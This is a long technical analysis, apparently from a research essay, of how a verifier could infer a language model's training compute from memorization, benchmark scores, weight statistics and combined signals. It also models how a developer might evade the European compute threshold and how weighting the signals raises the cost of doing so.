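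Memorized passages are weaker evidence of how long a model was trained. Software licences and famous speeches appear on so many web pages that any large model will have been trained on them thousands of times. A very low loss on them is evidence of repetition, but the declared run alone would have included enough repetition to produce it.

The average gap between a model's losses on training text and on similar text it has never seen probably shrinks as the model trains on more fresh text, so a larger gap would not be evidence of more training compute. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights can store at most 1.12 trillion bits. Even if it used all of them to remember particular passages, it would have only 0.07 bits per token after 15 trillion tokens and 0.03 after 40 trillion. Choi and colleagues also found that a model's advantage on a stretch of training text fades after training moves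 on to other text, so the gap in a finished model would mostly reflect recent or repeated data.

The verifier doesn't have the training text either. It could compare the model's loss on public text from before and after the developer stopped collecting data, but newer text also has new names and topics, which alone would raise the loss. The gap in loss may be more useful for detecting many passes over a small dataset, like the 164 passes in the European Commission's worked example.

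### From benchmark scores to compute

Capability is easier to measure than loss on rare facts, and analysts already infer compute from it using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of AI models, describes the procedure. For each benchmark, analysts fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. They then read off the compute that corresponds to the score of a model whose compute is undisclosed, and check the result by holding out some of the scores. Epoch AI did this in January 2025 for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and called the results more speculative than most of its other estimates.

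A single benchmark is too imprecise to reliably distinguish the declared run from the real one in the example. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, the 2.7-fold difference between the two runs would change the score by about five points. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

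Combining many benchmarks reduces that noise. In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty and a slope:

score = σ(slope_b × (C_m − difficulty_b))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together lets analysts compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark. Epoch AI publishes an index built this way, which covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models according to its *Included benchmarks* page.

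To connect capability with training compute F, they used

C = k × ln F + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k within families whose members share a training recipe, since b should be the same for all of them. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168. On that average, the real run should be 0.165 units more capable than the declared one. With the lowest k, the same 0.165 units would imply a fourfold difference in compute, and with the highest a 2.3-fold difference.

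Uncertainty of that size is common. Models came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that large developers report than on benchmarks they don't, which is enough to double the inferred compute, although the difference could be due to chance. Developers working at the same time also use different recipes. Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5, released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute.

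### A year of progress

Reaching a given score takes less compute every year because developers find better algorithms and data. This is usually called algorithmic progress, and estimates of its speed vary enormously.

A 2024 study by Anson Ho and others found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. The December 2025 paper found a sixfold yearly fall, with results for different Llama families ranging from no fall to a 50-fold one. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) starts from the 2024 study and is by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and found a 16-fold or 60-fold yearly fall, depending on how it averaged the data.

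Suppose a reference model trained with 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP reaches a certain score, and the disputed model reaches the same score a year later. The table shows how much compute each estimate then implies for the disputed model. The last column shows how long progress alone would take to account for the 2.7-fold difference in compute between the declared and the real run.

| Source of estimate | Fall per year | Implied compute (FLOP) | Time to offset a 2.7-fold difference |
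|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | 3× | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 7 months |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60× | 2.8 × 10²³ | 3 months |

Every figure in the third column is below the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the developer declared. A verifier who used year-old reference models without correcting for progress would put the disputed model over the European threshold, even though its score is consistent with an honest declaration. Correcting for progress still leaves the model's training compute uncertain, because the corrected figures differ from each other by a factor of 20.

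The estimates measure somewhat different things. MIRI's measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once one developer has reached it. This may be faster than progress at the frontier, because later developers can copy methods and learn from the earlier model's output. For each capability level, the analysis fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The rates vary widely. In the main results of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, the yearly fall ranges from twofold at one level to 30,000-fold at another, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Grok 3 by about a week with far less compute.

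A critic in the comments argued that such a spread shows that the method is unreliable, and that newer models look better partly because developers tune them for benchmarks. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. The critic still predicted a fall of about 13-fold on the same measure over the following year, but expected it to overstate real progress. They disagree mostly about how much of the fall is real progress, and a verifier comparing scores with compute has to allow for all of it, including the part that comes from tuning.

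One check in the analysis compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. A verifier who calibrated on the older model would have overestimated the newer model's training compute at least tenfold, even though both came from the same developer.

The correction may also change with the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructed, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help large runs more than small ones: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the Chinchilla study's new balance between parameters and data. The experiments used only up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the reconstruction extrapolates from them to 10²³. If the finding holds, a correction measured on small models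 could be badly wrong at 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Why ability and compute come apart

Those two changes can't explain much of the difference between recent models, because nearly all of them have both. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a rough guess of tenfold progress a year, with a range from 2 to 50, and suggests that better data may account for most of it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

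Some of that better data is distilled from other models. A teacher model's output can carry more information per token than ordinary text, so the student's losses and abilities should resemble those of a model trained for longer. Ho and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main analysis for this reason, but acknowledge that developers often don't disclose distillation. A verifier can't simply exclude distilled models, because the disputed model may be one of them.

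Reinforcement learning distorts these estimates the most. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Its best guess is that o1 started from GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, and o1 scored 77%. At 12 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, a verifier would infer from those scores that o1 took about 260 times as much as GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from the longer reasoning, which uses compute when the model answers rather than during training. Reinforcement learning may have less effect on tests of obscure factual knowledge, since practice at reasoning teaches few new facts.

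### The least compute and the compute actually used

Analysts can fit curves to existing models to estimate how much compute a typical developer would have used to reach a given benchmark score. An estimate of about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't contradict a developer's declaration of 6.3 × 10²⁴. To contradict it, a verifier would need evidence that nobody could have reached the score with the declared compute, and the curves don't provide that.

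A single counterexample refutes the second claim. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3.2-Exp, which it released in September 2025. Any developer whose model scored no higher could have cited V3.2-Exp as proof that 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP was enough. Even without a public counterexample, the developer could claim to have a better, secret training recipe, and the verifier would have trouble disproving that.

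The legal threshold applies to the compute the developer actually used. Casper and colleagues would count even multiplications by zero that the final model didn't strictly need. A wasteful run could exceed the threshold and still produce a mediocre model, so a low score doesn't show that the developer stayed under it, even if the verifier is sure that the model isn't hiding any ability. A high score can justify asking for the training records, but it may result from a good teacher model or good data instead of a longer run.

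## How can several signals be combined into one compute estimate?

Each of the four signals, on its own, leaves the verifier unsure whether the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens or 40 trillion. Combining them should help, because an error in one signal may cancel an error in another. It helps less if their errors tend to be in the same direction for the same model.

### What researchers have built

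No published estimator of training compute seems to combine all four signals. The closest is Epoch AI's benchmark procedure, which uses only capability. Epoch's analysts then adjust the result using what they know about the developer's hardware. Each estimate in their database has a label that gives its 90% confidence interval: a factor of 3 either way for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". A speculative estimate centred on the real run's 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have an interval from 5 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

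Work on estimating a model's size comes closer in method. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, showed models between 4 and 24 tokens from passages in 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible, and asked for the next word. For each text, Nikolić measured accuracy at six passage lengths, both raw and relative to obscure texts, which gave 444 numbers per model. Nikolić then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that varied most across models, and fitted a curve to convert that sum into a parameter count. When Nikolić held out each of 19 dense open models in turn, every estimate fell within a factor of two of the true count.

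A verifier with the model's weights can count the parameters, but it could still use a weighted sum like Nikolić's to reduce many overlapping measurements to one number. It would have to choose the coefficients differently, though. Nikolić's sum tracks size only because size varied most among the models studied. If training duration had varied more, the sum would have tracked duration instead. A verifier interested in duration should therefore set the coefficients using models whose token counts it knows. Nikolić also assumes that the developer isn't hiding anything.

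### A model of the measurements

Suppose the verifier measures signal i on a model whose size it knows. A simple statistical model of the result is

sᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ × log₁₀ D + cᵢ₁z₁ + cᵢ₂z₂ + … + eᵢ

The baseline aᵢ depends on the model's size. The slope bᵢ is how much the signal changes when the number of training tokens, D, rises tenfold. Each z is a nuisance factor, such as the learning rate or data quality, and each c measures how strongly that factor affects the signal. The last term, eᵢ, is random noise. Because the verifier can count the parameters, an error in log₁₀ D produces an equal error in log₁₀ of compute.

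Earlier work gives rough slopes for three signals. The logarithm of quantization damage has a slope of about 0.53 in the Pythia fit. Capability on Ho and colleagues' scale rises by about 0.39 for every tenfold increase in compute. The logarithm of the part of the loss due to limited training has a slope of about −0.37. Nobody has established the size, or even the sign, of the slope for the weight spectrum.

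The error in a signal's estimate of log₁₀ D is its noise divided by its slope, so a signal with a steep slope can still be poor if it is noisy. Denain reports that scores on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, rise by 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, against 12 for GPQA Diamond, but are much noisier. If differences in recipe make capability vary by 0.15 among models with the same training compute, and the slope is 0.39, the error is 0.15/0.39, or about 0.4, which is a factor of 2.5 in tokens.

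A nuisance factor such as batch size can overwhelm a measurement. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) compares two 170-million-parameter models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, one in 20,000 steps and the other, with smaller batches, in 200,000. A measure of how abruptly the final layer changes the model's internal state was 1.93 in the first and 7.24 in the second. Anyone using that measure to estimate training length would wrongly conclude that the two models were trained on very different amounts of data.

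### The best weights

The nuisance factors and the noise together make up each signal's error. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of these errors. Its diagonal holds the variance of each error, and its other entries measure how much two errors move together. The verifier subtracts the baselines and takes a weighted sum:

estimate of log₁₀ D = w₁(s₁ − a₁) + w₂(s₂ − a₂) + w₃(s₃ − a₃) + w₄(s₄ − a₄)

The estimate should rise by one when log₁₀ D rises by one, so the weights have to satisfy wᵀb = 1. Among all such weights, the best ones minimize the variance of the estimate, wᵀΣw. Using a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint gives 2Σw = λb, so w must be proportional to Σ⁻¹b. Rescaling to meet the constraint gives

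w = Σ⁻¹b / (bᵀΣ⁻¹b)

and the variance of the estimate is 1 / (bᵀΣ⁻¹b). Statisticians call this method generalized least squares. If the errors are independent, each signal's weight is proportional to its slope divided by its error variance.

When errors are correlated, even a signal that doesn't respond to training length can improve the combined estimate. Suppose the weight spectrum depends on the learning rate but not the token count, and its variation has a correlation of 0.8 with the error in the estimate from quantization damage. If damage alone gives an error of 0.4 in log₁₀ D, subtracting the part that the spectrum predicts cuts the error to 0.4 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.24. The evidence that spectra track token count is weak, so this kind of correction may be the best use for them.

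No choice of weights can remove the effect of a nuisance factor that moves every signal exactly as extra tokens would. Better data lowers loss and raises benchmark scores, much as a longer run does, so a verifier would need another signal that responds differently to data quality. These weights are also best only if the developer is honest, since the most accurate signal may be the easiest to fake.

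### What shared errors cost

Suppose each of the four signals yields its own estimate of log₁₀ D with an error of 0.4. That is an assumption, but a reasonable one: Epoch AI's "confident" and "likely" labels correspond to errors of about 0.29 and 0.61. With equal errors, and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the best weights are a quarter each. The error of the average is then

0.4 × √((1 + 3ρ) / 4)

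The standard error of the combined estimate is 0.20 if the four signals' errors are independent and 0.33 if their correlation ρ is 0.6. The difference between 15 and 40 trillion tokens is 0.43 in log₁₀ D, which is 2.1 standard errors in the independent case and 1.3 in the correlated case. With a single signal it is 1.1 standard errors, so the other three signals add very little when the errors are correlated.

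More signals of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because with a correlation of 0.6 the error stays above 0.31 however many the verifier adds. Adding one estimate with an unrelated source of error, such as one based on a partial record of chip use, would lower the error to 0.26, even if that estimate were no more accurate than the others.

Nobody has measured the real correlations. A correlation of 0.6 is plausible for some pairs, because the learning rate affects both damage and spectra, and distillation affects both loss and capability. Measuring the correlations would take many reference models. With ten independent models, a measured correlation of 0.6 between two signals would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. Combining the signals roughly halves the error at the low end of that range and hardly helps at the high end. The matrix Σ for four signals has ten separate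 entries to estimate, so with few reference models a plain average may well be more accurate than weights computed from a poor estimate of Σ.

### Rules for raising an alarm

A regulator also has to decide whether to challenge the declared figure. It could raise an alarm when the average of the four estimates is too far above 15 trillion tokens, when any one of them is, or only when all of them are. It could also add a consistency check, which raises an alarm if the signals disagree too much.

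The table compares these rules for the example, assuming normally distributed errors. The false-alarm columns show how often an honest developer triggers an alarm when each test has a 5% false-alarm rate. The detection columns assume that the model was actually trained on 40 trillion tokens and that the regulator has adjusted the tests so that the whole rule has a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Rule | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, correlation 0.6 | Detection, independent errors | Detection, correlation 0.6 |
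|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal only | 5% | 5% | 28% | 28% |
| Average | 5% | 5% | 69% | 35% |
| Any signal | 19% | 13% | 40% | 32% |
| All signals | under 0.01% | 0.5% | 50% | 33% |
| Average plus consistency check | 10% | 10% | 58% | 27% |

An "any signal" rule gives an honest developer four chances of being wrongly flagged. Requiring all four signals to agree protects honest developers almost completely, but without adjusted thresholds it would catch the 40-trillion-token model less than 1% of the time if the errors are independent, and 8% of the time if they are correlated. When the rules have equal false-alarm rates, averaging the signals catches the most cheats. But with correlated errors, none of the rules catches much more than a third of cheats, so finding signals with different sources of error helps more than refining the rule.

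### Checking whether the signals agree

For the consistency check, the verifier first computes the best combined estimate and works out what each signal should have been if that estimate were right. Let r be the list of differences between the measured and expected signals. The test statistic is

Q = rᵀΣ⁻¹r

In the example, Q is the sum of the squared deviations of the four estimates from their average, divided by 0.16 × (1 − ρ). If the developer is honest and the model resembles the reference models, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom and exceeds 7.8 only 5% of the time. Correlation makes this check more sensitive, because shared errors cancel out when the verifier compares the signals.

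The test still detects only large disagreements. If three signals pointed to 40 trillion tokens and the fourth to 15 trillion, Q would be 0.9 with independent errors and 2.1 with a correlation of 0.6. For Q to exceed 7.8, the fourth signal would have to differ from the others by a factor of about 20 with independent errors and 6.6 with correlated ones.

Some models from honest developers would fail the check by a wide margin. OpenAI's o1 scored as if it had about 260 times the training compute of GPT-4o. If the other three signals had stayed at GPT-4o's level, Q would have been at least 27. A failed check means the model is unlike the reference models, which could as easily be due to a new training method as to evasion.

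The check also somewhat reduces the power to detect evasion. Under these assumptions the average and the disagreement are statistically independent, so testing each at a 5% false-alarm rate gives a combined rate of about 10%, and the regulator has to make both tests stricter to bring it back to 5%. The check doesn't help catch a developer who lied about the token count but left the weights alone, because all four signals agree on the longer run.

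### Learning the rule from examples

A verifier could train a classifier on models with known training histories instead of choosing a formula. A classifier can learn relationships that a weighted sum misses, for example that quantization damage correlates with the number of training tokens only under some learning-rate schedules. But no formula gives the classifier's false-alarm rate, so the verifier has to measure it on honestly reported models that the classifier has never seen. If it flagged none of 20 such models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%.

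Earlier work has used networks' weights to infer how they were trained. In *Classifying the classifier* (2020), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues trained 16,000 small image-recognition networks with randomly chosen settings and saved 320,000 snapshots of their weights. They then trained classifiers to predict the settings from the weights. The classifiers identified the dataset, the optimizer and several other choices fairly accurately, and those that used simple statistics for each layer did almost as well as a deep network.

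They did not try to recover training length. Their results could help control for nuisance factors, since a verifier who could identify the optimizer from the weights could compare the model only with reference models that used the same one. But the method failed to recover batch size, which can strongly affect other measurements. The initialization was especially easy to recover, but weight decay should erase it in a run of 15 trillion tokens. Traces of the optimizer were mostly in the bias terms (constants added to a layer's output), which Meta's Llama models don't have.

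In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how much data a model was fine-tuned on. LoRA is an efficient form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to each matrix. The researchers fine-tuned more than 2,000 copies of the image generator Stable Diffusion on sets of different sizes, then estimated the size of each set from the singular values of the corrections. For sets of one to six images, their estimates were off by 0.36 images on average and exactly right 69% of the time. For sets of up to 1,000 images, they were off by 42 on average, though the method only had to choose among five possible sizes.

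The closest precedent for using spectra to measure training, by Salama and colleagues, measured dataset size rather than compute. They varied the size of the dataset and kept the other settings fixed, including the number of training steps, so the models took about the same compute. Smaller datasets produced larger singular values, probably because the models overfitted to a few repeated images. Flipping images horizontally during training, an ordinary change in data handling, cut accuracy from 86% to 60% on sets of up to 50 images. Salama and colleagues leave pretraining as an open problem.

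They also compared ways of combining evidence, although they combined layers of one model instead of different kinds of signal. On the sets of up to 50 images, a majority vote among the layers had an average error of 1.48 images. Averaging the layers' answers raised the error to 3.57, and a single classifier that used all the layers had an error of 7.33. The vote had an advantage because only six answers were possible, and an average can fall between them. The single classifier probably had too many inputs for its 90 training examples. A compute classifier would also have too few examples, because few large models have public training histories.

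Other researchers have inferred the type of training data from a model's weights. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares a base model with its fine-tuned version and measures which kinds of text would have pushed the weights in the direction they moved. It estimated the share of each category with an average error of 0.046 for BERT, an early language model, and 0.104 for the smallest GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal shares. Knowing the data mixture would help a verifier correct the loss signal, but the method needs the weights from before training. For pretraining, those are random numbers that only the developer has. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) also deals with fine-tuning, and selects public texts that can stand in for the unknown data.

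### From small open models to frontier models

All of these methods need reference models, and the available ones are much smaller than the models a regulator cares about. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, note that earlier weight-reading methods designed around a network's structure had been limited to networks with tens of thousands of parameters. The one exception they name was tested on a model with 111 million parameters, and their own work covers models with up to 86 million. The model in the example is about 630 times the size of the 111-million-parameter model.

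Less structured methods can use bigger models but run into missing documentation. Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, trained on about 2,000 vision models of up to 1.3 billion parameters from the Hugging Face website. Half of the models came with no information about their training data, and 31% had names that didn't indicate the architecture. These gaps mattered little for generating new weights, which was their main purpose, but a compute estimator can't learn from a model whose token count is missing.

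Extrapolation can turn a small error in a slope into a large error in the estimate. If the verifier's reference models centre on 100 billion training tokens and it overestimates a slope by 10%, it would estimate the 40-trillion-token run at 23 trillion tokens, just under the European threshold. If the verifier fits all four slopes on the same small models, and every signal flattens out in longer runs, all four estimates will be too low. Averaging can't correct this shared error, and the covariance matrix won't show it, because the verifier estimated the matrix on the small models too.

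Testing the estimator on held-out models can overstate its accuracy. Nikolić's 19 reference models include two 70-billion-parameter Llama models and two 405-billion-parameter Hermes models, so holding out one of these leaves a closely related model in the reference set. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses weight spectra to trace models' ancestry, found that training after pretraining barely changes the spectra. A base model and its fine-tuned descendants therefore provide little more than one data point for the spectral signal. A fairer test would hold out all of one developer's models at a time.

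A wider range of models also seems to produce larger errors. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated parameter counts from knowledge of obscure facts, using 93 open models from 19 developers. When Li held out one model at a time, 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three, compared with all of Nikolić's. The two methods also differ, which may explain part of the gap.

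Frontier developers also use designs and methods that are rare among small, well-documented models. Nikolić calibrated a curve on dense models, and it gave an estimate of 198 billion parameters for a mixture-of-experts model that has a trillion. Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's factual knowledge follows its total parameters more closely than its active ones, whereas training compute depends on the active ones. A verifier that inspected the architecture could apply the right formula, but would still need reference models with that kind of architecture to find the baselines and slopes.

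Llama 3.1 70B is a close reference for the declared run, with the same size and about the same number of training tokens. Comparing the disputed model directly with it would avoid extrapolation. However, Llama's training recipe has its own quirks, which add to those of the disputed model and raise the error of a single signal from 0.4 to 0.57. For the real run, the closest match in token count among the models discussed so far is Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens. It has about a ninth of the parameters, so the verifier would have to correct every signal for size, and the published corrections for quantization damage conflict.

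## When does combining signals make evasion more costly?

The detection rates for combined estimates assume a developer who lied about the token count but left the weights alone. A developer who knows the estimator can also change the model until the estimate falls. Using four signals instead of one can make this harder, because the developer may have to disguise each of them. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009), in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, found that designers of security systems rely on the same intuition. For example, an impostor who must pass both a face scanner and a fingerprint reader needs two fakes instead of one. Extra signals don't make evasion harder if one signal is easy to shift and the verifier gives it too much weight, or if a single change to the model shifts every signal at once.

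A simple model, derived for this problem and not previously published, shows when combining signals helps. Economists have studied closely related models.

### The price of a lower estimate

The verifier again uses a weighted sum, wᵀs, with wᵀb = 1, where s is now the list of signals with their baselines subtracted. The developer shifts the signals by a list of amounts, a, and pays

cost = aᵀMa

For two signals, the cost is M₁₁a₁² + 2M₁₂a₁a₂ + M₂₂a₂². The diagonal entries of M determine the cost of shifting each signal alone, and the off-diagonal entry M₁₂ determines how the shifts interact. If M₁₂ is negative, shifting one signal lowers the cost of shifting the other in the same direction. Small shifts cost little, and doubling both shifts quadruples the total cost.

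Evasion can use extra compute, reduce capability or sacrifice anything else the developer values. The verifier can count all of these together as long as it can convert them into one unit. By Ho and colleagues' average, for example, losing 0.01 units of capability is equivalent to losing about 6% of the training compute.

To lower the estimate by Δ as cheaply as possible, the developer minimizes aᵀMa subject to wᵀa = −Δ. A Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint gives 2Ma = −λw, so a must be proportional to M⁻¹w. Rescaling to meet the constraint gives

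a = −Δ × M⁻¹w / (wᵀM⁻¹w)

and substituting this into the cost gives

evasion cost = Δ² / (wᵀM⁻¹w)

The developer concentrates on signals that carry a lot of weight and cost little to shift. To pass off the 40-trillion-token run as one of 15 trillion, it needs a Δ of 0.43. Getting the run just under the European threshold takes a Δ of only 0.23, which costs 28% as much.

### The best weights and the limit on any estimator

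The verifier wants evasion to be expensive, so it should make wᵀM⁻¹w as small as possible while keeping wᵀb = 1. That is the least-squares problem again, with M⁻¹ in place of the error covariance Σ. The solution is

w = Mb / (bᵀMb)

and the evasion cost becomes Δ²bᵀMb. These weights favour signals that are expensive to shift, whereas least squares favours accurate ones. The two sets of weights agree if M is proportional to Σ⁻¹, and there is no reason to expect that.

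A more complex estimator can't make evasion more costly. Suppose the developer shifts every signal by −bΔ. For a Δ of 0.43, that means cutting quantization damage by 41%, lowering capability by 0.17 units, and shifting the other signals to match. The disguised model then has the same signals, with the same spread of errors, as an undisguised model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Neither a consistency check nor a classifier trained on thousands of examples could distinguish them. Any estimator that gives the right answer for the undisguised model must give the same answer for the disguised one. This perfect imitation costs Δ²bᵀMb, so no such estimator can make evasion cost more. The best linear weights reach that limit, and perfect imitation is the lowest-cost attack against them.

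Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved the closest published result. Their attacker can alter each example within some limit. If the attacker can make two examples from different classes identical, every classifier must get at least one of them wrong. Pairing as many such examples as possible gives the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derived similar bounds, which depend on how the two classes are distributed and not on the classifier.

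The developer can always imitate a 15-trillion-token training run perfectly by stopping at 15 trillion tokens and giving up the value that the other 25 trillion would have added to the model. Evasion can therefore never cost more than that value, and if it cost exactly that much, the developer would gain nothing by cheating. At the other extreme, some compute leaves no trace, such as the compute the private generator used to produce rejected text that never reached the model. For that compute, b is zero, so evasion costs nothing regardless of the weights the verifier chooses.

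### How a cheap signal weakens an average

Suppose the verifier has two signals and divides each by its slope, so that b = (1, 1). The costs are independent, and one signal costs four times as much to shift as the other:

M = [[1, 0], [0, 4]]

Evading the cheap signal alone costs the developer 1 × Δ², and evading the expensive one alone costs 4 × Δ². Evading their plain average costs 3.2 × Δ², so the average is easier to evade than the expensive signal alone. The developer's cheapest way to lower the average by Δ is to lower the cheap signal by 1.6Δ and the expensive one by 0.4Δ. Weighting the cheap signal by 0.2 and the expensive one by 0.8 gives the highest evasion cost, 5 × Δ², which is the sum of the two separate costs.

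When the costs are independent, a plain average of two signals is harder to evade than the better signal only if the better one costs less than three times as much to shift as the other. A plain average can do even worse with more signals. If four signals cost 0.1, 4, 4 and 4 to shift, shifting their plain average costs 1.5, while shifting the average with the best weights costs 12.1. The developer can shift the plain average by Δ by shifting only the first signal by 4Δ, so this never costs more than 16 times as much as shifting that signal by Δ, however costly the others are.

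The best weights are less accurate on honest models. If the two signals have independent errors with a variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.50, while the combination using the best weights has a variance of 0.68. The table also includes a compromise between the two. Its last two columns assume that each signal has an error of 0.4 in log₁₀ D and that the verifier sets the alarm threshold so that 5% of honest 15-trillion-token models trigger it.

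| Estimate | Weights (cheap, expensive) | Variance | Evasion cost (× Δ²) | Chance of catching the undisguised 40-trillion-token model | Cost of cutting that chance to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap signal only | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 28% | 0.08 |
| Expensive signal only | 0, 1 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 28% | 0.32 |
| Plain average | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 44% | 0.33 |
| Compromise | 1/3, 2/3 | 0.56 | 4.5 | 41% | 0.45 |
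| Best weights | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.68 | 5.0 | 36% | 0.47 |

The fourth column gives the right ranking for a developer who wants to look no more suspicious than an honest one, because that developer has to shift the estimate by the full 0.43. A developer who will accept a 10% risk of being flagged can shift it by less, especially if the estimate is noisy, because the verifier then has to set a higher alarm threshold to protect honest developers. At that risk, evading the average costs the same as evading the expensive signal. The compromise looks like the best choice here, since it costs nearly as much to evade as the best weights and catches more of the developers who don't try to disguise their compute.

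The compromise belongs to a family of weights proportional to

(Σ + κM⁻¹)⁻¹b

where κ sets how much the verifier worries about evasion. A κ of zero gives the least-squares weights and a very large κ gives the best weights against evasion. The compromise in the table has a κ of 2. A second theorem by Bhagoji and colleagues supports this choice of family. When both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, they found that a linear rule is the best possible classifier, that the attacker's best move is a constant shift, and that the best weights depend on the attacker's budget. Applied to an attacker with a quadratic cost, their solution has the form above, and κ grows with the budget. Their attacker can alter examples from both classes, though, whereas honest developers don't disguise anything.

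### When one change moves both signals

The costs in that example were independent. Now suppose that whatever lowers one signal tends to lower the other:

M = [[4, −3.5], [−3.5, 4]]

The least costly way to lower either signal by Δ also lowers the other by 0.875Δ, and costs 0.94 × Δ². Holding the other signal fixed would raise the cost to 4 × Δ², so the developer has no reason to do that. Lowering both signals by the full Δ costs 1.0 × Δ². Adding the second signal therefore raises the evasion cost by less than 7%, and no choice of weights can raise it further.

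A verifier could easily overestimate the cost of evasion. If it measured the cost of shifting each signal while holding the other fixed, then added the two costs as if they were independent, it would expect shifting both to cost 8 × Δ², which is eight times the actual cost of Δ².

If both signals have the same diagonal entry m and the off-diagonal entry is r × m, a short calculation gives the benefit of combining them:

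cost for the pair / cost for one signal = 2 / (1 − r)

In the example, r is −0.875, and lowering both signals costs 1.07 times as much as lowering one. With independent costs, it would cost twice as much. If r were +0.875, lowering each signal alone would still cost 0.94 × Δ², but lowering both would cost 15 × Δ², or 16 times as much, because the least costly way to lower one signal would raise the other and the developer would have to undo that increase. Averaging several versions of the weights may be a mild case of this. It makes the run look shorter by lowering quantization damage, but it often also lowers the loss slightly, which makes the run look longer.

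Combining signals therefore helps most when the easiest way to disguise one signal makes the model look more trained on another. The verifier can't learn whether this is so by studying models from honest developers, because two signals may have unrelated errors across those models and still respond to the same deliberate change. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, list correlations between features as a constraint on attackers, who can't modify correlated features independently. Such a correlation hinders the developer only if disguising one signal moves the other in the wrong direction. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, evaded ensembles of decision trees, so using many detectors doesn't by itself prevent evasion.

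### Sums, alarms and even weights

Earlier theory on combined detectors mostly assumes that all features are equally hard to change. In their 2009 chapter, Biggio and colleagues modelled a spam filter that adds up the scores of several detectors and blocks a message whose total reaches a threshold. They assumed that lowering any detector's score by one point takes the spammer one unit of effort, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The minimum effort needed to evade the filter is then the total score minus the threshold. A new, well-trained detector raises the total for spam, so evasion takes more effort. This is a formal argument for adding detectors, but it can't show the harm that an easily fooled one does, because it assumes that every detector's score is equally hard to lower.

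They also analysed a system that splits the features among several detectors and raises an alarm if any detector does. An attacker must evade every detector that would have caught the original message, which can require changing more features than evading a single weighted sum would.

In the model of training compute, this is the "any signal" rule, which uses the highest of the separate estimates, so the developer has to lower all of them by Δ. With independent costs of 1 and 4, that costs 5 × Δ², as much as evasion costs under the best weights, and the verifier doesn't need to know M to choose the rule. (If the best weights include a negative one, the developer may be able to reduce its cost by lowering some signals further than necessary.) The drawback is again noise. With the same 5% false-alarm rate, this rule would catch the undisguised 40-trillion-token model 34% of the time, compared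 with 44% for the average. Reducing the chance of being caught from 34% to 10% would cost the developer 0.37, which is more than under the average but less than under the compromise.

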